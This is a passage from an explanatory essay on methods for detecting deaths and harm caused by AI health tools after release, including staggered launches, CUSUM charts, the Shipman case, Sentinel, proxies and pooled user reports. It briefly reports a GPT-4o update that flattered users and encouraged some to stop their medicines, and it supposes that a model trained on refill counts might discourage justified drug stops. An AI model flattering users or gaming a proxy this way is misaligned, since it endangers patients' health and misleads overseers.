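Hospitals can't easily give two patients in neighboring beds different software, because the same nurse looks after both, but they can adopt the tool in stages. If a chain is going to install a sepsis alarm in 40 hospitals, it can draw lots and start ten of them each quarter, which leaves some hospitals without the alarm for comparison during the first nine months. Few administrators should object, since every hospital gets the alarm in the end and most chains install software in stages anyway. The chain would need to choose the order by lot, though, because otherwise the best-run hospitals tend to go first.

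The comparison ends when the last ten hospitals switch on the tool. A staggered launch is therefore good at finding harm that appears within weeks, such as missed sepsis, but poor at finding harm that takes years, such as doctors gradually losing a skill. To find slow harm, the chain would have to make some hospitals wait much longer or switch the tool off from time to time at randomly chosen hospitals.

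### Looking every month without a stream of false alarms

Anyone running a holdout group will want to check the deaths every month, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If an analyst tests the growing data ten times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Waiting for a single test at the end would keep that chance at 5%, but if the system is harmful, people would stay exposed to it until then.

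The CUSUM chart, which Brownstein's team applied to heart attacks in Boston, handles repeated checking by keeping a running total. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) developed a version for surgery that adjusts for how sick each patient was before the operation.

Take an invented hospital that has started using a triage tool. The analyst first adds up each patient's predicted risk of death, based on age and illness, and gets ten expected deaths a month. She then decides what size of rise to look for, say 50%, or a relative risk (R) of 1.5. Every month she calculates a score:

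**score = observed deaths × ln(R) − expected deaths × (R − 1)**

ln is the natural logarithm, so the score is 0.405 times the observed deaths, minus 5. It is positive when the month's deaths are more likely under a 50% rise than under no rise. She adds it to the running total and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, so that a long good spell can't cancel out a later bad one. When the total passes 3, she investigates.

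| Month | Deaths (10 expected) | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12 | −0.13 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.49 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 15 | +1.08 | 3.11 (alarm) |

None of these months looks very unusual alone. Chance would produce a month as bad as the worst one, with 16 deaths, about one time in 20. But 57 people died in the last four months, when the analyst expected 40. A second chart that works in the same way but looks for a fall in deaths would show whether the tool was saving lives.

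Raising the alarm line makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With the line at 3, false alarms at one hospital are on average at least 20 months apart, and usually much further. If they came once in 100 months, a regulator watching 1,000 hospitals would still get ten a month. Hubig et al. (2020) warn that false alarms erode trust in the method.

Smaller effects take far more deaths to detect. If the tool raises deaths by 50%, the total reaches 3 after about 28 expected deaths, or roughly three months at this hospital. A chart set to find a 5% rise would need about 2,400 expected deaths, or 20 years. A hundred such hospitals could pool their deaths and reach that number in less than three months, but predicting 5% too few deaths would then set off the alarm just as a 5% rise in deaths would. A holdout group avoids this problem because the expected number comes from deaths in that group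 instead of a prediction.

### Harold Shipman's patients

The most famous test of these charts concerns Harold Shipman, an English GP who killed his patients, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and identified 45 probable ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an earlier comparison of the death certificates he signed with those signed by other local doctors. By 1998, the year of his arrest, he had signed 175 more than expected for women aged 65 or over and 49 more for men of that age. This excess almost exactly matched the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry later confirmed case by case.

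With the right data, a CUSUM chart could in theory have raised the alarm about Harold Shipman at the end of 1985, after he had killed more than 60 people but 13 years before his arrest. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which records they used and whom they compared him with. In practice, nobody had figures on the death rates of individual GPs.

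The inquiry asked the Imperial College team whether such monitoring was feasible. The team ran charts for 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999, and 12 crossed the alarm line, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained why they crossed it. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, because the records contained little about how ill their patients were. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the charts as a screening tool for deciding where to investigate, with several careful steps before anyone makes an accusation.

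An alarm about an AI tool would need the same caution, since a hospital that opens a hospice ward will have more deaths whatever its software does. Rasmussen et al. (2018) suggest comparing groups of patients before and after the alarm, because the chart does not show the cause. Knowing when the software changed would also help, which is another reason to log the version.

Shipman's charts were designed to detect much larger effects than most AI effects are likely to be. Designers often set such charts to detect a doubling of the death rate. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011) also used a doubling of the odds when it reran 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts through an automated test. A chart with that setting would miss a 5% rise in the death rate for decades.

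### What the FDA's Sentinel system does

The rofecoxib affair helped persuade Congress in 2007 to order the FDA to build a system that would search for drug risks without waiting for doctors to report them. The system, Sentinel, uses the records of health insurers and hospital systems covering many millions of Americans. These organizations keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they return mostly summary figures. To investigate whether a new diabetes drug causes heart failure, for example, regulators can compare its users with similar users of an older drug.

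Sentinel can also repeat an analysis as new data arrive, with limits on false alarms like those of the CUSUM chart. But the FDA mostly uses it to answer questions its staff have already thought to ask. Regulators also use it to decide whether they need to order a company to run a new study.

In 2026 the system still monitors medical products, and it would capture very little about AI use. Pharmacy claims show which drug a patient received and on which day, but no insurance claim shows that she asked a chatbot about it, and few show which software set her priority in the emergency department. Insurance records also miss many deaths outside hospital unless they are linked to death records. The system's design would still suit AI well. If each hospital recorded, in a common format, the software version that handled each patient, a regulator could check across all of them at once whether deaths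 had changed after an update.

### Faster outcomes, and how they mislead

Deaths are rare and data on them reach researchers slowly, so a monitor will rely on proxies, which are outcomes that happen sooner and more often. In the blood thinner study, detecting a change in missed refills took less than 1% as many people as detecting the change in deaths. Pharmacies record refills within a day. Hospitals can measure how long heart attack patients waited before coming in, and insurers can count how many denials they reversed.

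The standard warning about proxies comes from heart medicine. People with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress the beats, and anyone monitoring heartbeats alone would have reported a success. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

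A proxy for harm from AI could mislead in the same way. Missed refills may be a good sign if a patient stopped a drug because a chatbot noticed that it should not be taken with another. More emergency visits could mean that a chatbot is frightening healthy people or that it is finding heart attacks early. The number of reversed denials is an even worse proxy because it depends on who appeals. Suppose two insurers each wrongly deny 1,000 requests. At the first, 20% of those patients appeal and win. At the second, where the appeal form is harder to find, 2% do. The first insurer has 200 reversals and the second has 20, so the second looks ten times as safe.

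The monitor should choose proxies whose effect on deaths is already known from trials, such as stopping a blood thinner. It should count the good and bad results of the same decision together, here strokes and bleeds, and occasionally check the proxies against actual deaths. Companies should not train their models to improve a proxy, because a model trained to keep refill numbers high may do so by discouraging people from stopping even when they have good reason to.

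### Reports from users

Users sometimes notice a fault in a system before it shows up in any statistic. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and users began posting examples of absurd flattery, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It has since said that its pre-launch trials with small groups of users had looked good because people liked the new model, so it had relied on a misleading proxy there too.

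Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, want to make such reporting systematic. Anyone affected by a particular system could file a report, an administrator would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger a set response, such as a return to the previous version. The administrator could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator. They point out that the flattery was easy to spot and funny to share, but a fault that affects a small group in an undramatic way would not spread on social media. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

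Some groups may report harm more readily than others, so pooled reports need some allowance for this. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. For example, people over 75 might make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 17.5% of the reports of harm, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If no group is more than 25% readier to report harm than the average, older people's risk of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The test runs as reports arrive and controls false alarms across all the groups it checks. On past data about vaccines and mortgages, it found groups already known to have been worse off, using only a fraction of the reports.

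However, if a system harms every group equally, no group will stand out and this test will find nothing. User reports, like the incident databases, depend on somebody suspecting the system, so they are most useful for finding bad advice early, from people who noticed it and were not harmed.

### Which method suits which harm

The times in this table are rough, and they assume an effect of moderate size on a widely used system.

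| Method | Acute harm | Chronic harm | Time to an answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Good | Poor | Days to months | Someone who suspects the system |
| Pooled user reports | Good for bad advice that users recognize | Poor for deaths, fair for warning signs | Days to weeks | Many reports, and the makeup of the user population |
| CUSUM chart of deaths | Good if the rise is large | Fair if many hospitals pool their data | Months to years | Deaths, and an accurate expected number |
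| Linked records without random assignment | Fair | Fair, with a risk of confounding | One to several years | Each person's exposure, health and date of death |
| Holdout group with faster outcomes | Good | Good if the proxy is sound | Weeks to months | Random assignment, plus refills or hospital visits |
| Holdout group or staggered launch with death records | Good | Best, if the comparison lasts long enough | One to several years | Random assignment, dates of death and very many people |

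A cheap monitoring system would use user reports and prescription refills to choose which questions to test with a holdout group, then check the answers against death records a year or two later.

### Who does part of this already

The Nairobi trial of AI Consult came closest to the full design because it combined random assignment with logged alerts and follow-up, but it had far too few deaths to compare. Medicare has comparison states for its WISeR pilot but did not choose them at random. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic tool that sorts conversations with its Claude models into topics. Clio can show that many people are asking about their heart pills, but not what happened to those people. One hospital system has had staff report errors by software that writes up doctors' notes. Their reports could reveal, for example, that the software tends to get drug schedules wrong.

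The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring after release. England has a national system that alerts hospitals to unusually high death rates. Such a system could detect deaths caused by a dangerous hospital tool even if nobody knew that software was the cause. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) studied how death rates changed after the alerts. The effect of an alert is hard to judge because a rate high enough to trigger one would often fall anyway.

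No company or regulator seems to have publicly combined a log, a holdout group and linked death records for a consumer chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each randomly assign more people in an afternoon than the IRS did.

### Is it wrong to withhold a helpful tool?

If the IRS estimate is right, about 115 people in the control group died because they did not get a letter. An AI company that holds back a good health assistant could cause similar harm.

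But the Treasury could not afford to write to everyone, so some people were going to miss out anyway, and choosing them at random cost nothing extra. Most launches are gradual for similar reasons. Withholding a tool is also easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether it helps, as is true of nearly every AI health product now on sale. Once a sequential test shows a clear benefit or a clear harm, the company can end the comparison early. A holdout becomes hard to defend if it continues after that, or if it takes away something that people already rely on.

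Consent is a harder question. Technology companies compare versions of their products on millions of people without asking each of them. Most users would presumably not mind tests of button colors, but they may object to tests of advice on stopping a heart drug. An independent ethics board should review studies of such advice, and users should at least be able to find out that the company runs them and opt out.

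### Privacy

A randomized study could compare deaths without linking anyone's chats to their death record, which avoids creating a file that would be terrible to leak. The company could send a trusted agency a list of names with a code for the old or new version and nothing about the conversations. The agency would match the list to death records and return only the number of deaths in each group, so the company would not learn who had died. This works because random assignment makes the two groups alike, so nobody needs medical histories to adjust for differences.

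The agency would still learn that the people on the list used the product and, if the study covered only those who asked about a blood thinner, that they had asked about one. Adding decoy names, with codes that the company later ignores, would hide this at little cost. The death index does not offer such a service today, so somebody would have to set one up.

One of Gelman's readers complained that outsiders could not check the IRS data. An AI company's data would be harder to check, since the company also has a financial interest in the result. Qualified outside researchers should be able to repeat the analysis in a secure room, as they can with Medicare files.

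### Cost, and reasons not to look

The statistical analysis costs little, and so does random assignment for a company that already tests new versions on groups of users. Matching records and investigating alarms cost more. Hospitals with a few hundred beds can't be expected to do this alone, and they would gain little by trying because they have too few deaths to show a small effect. A shared system like Sentinel would spread the cost.

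Incentives are a more serious obstacle. A company that monitors deaths and finds 500 has produced evidence for lawsuits against itself. If it never looks, it can truthfully say that it knows of no harm. Merck's handling of the early rofecoxib results suggests that the temptation to avoid acknowledging harm is strong even when the trial data already exist. An AI company that finds it has saved lives will be eager to publish, so voluntary monitoring would give the public mostly favorable results.

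Lawmakers could require companies to register each study before it starts, so that a missing result would be easy to notice. Aviation offers one way to reduce the legal risk. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential American system get some protection from penalties. Extending that protection to companies would be controversial because it could deprive bereaved families of compensation, so it should cover only the act of looking for harm, not the harm itself.

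Medicare has more leverage, because it pays for much of the care that AI tools influence. It already pays for some new treatments only if the patients take part in a study, a policy called coverage with evidence development. It could apply the same condition to hospital software, or let insurers use AI to review prior authorization requests only if a random share of them went to human reviewers alone. The random assignment would also separate the effect of the software from the effect of prior authorization, which WISeR can't do.
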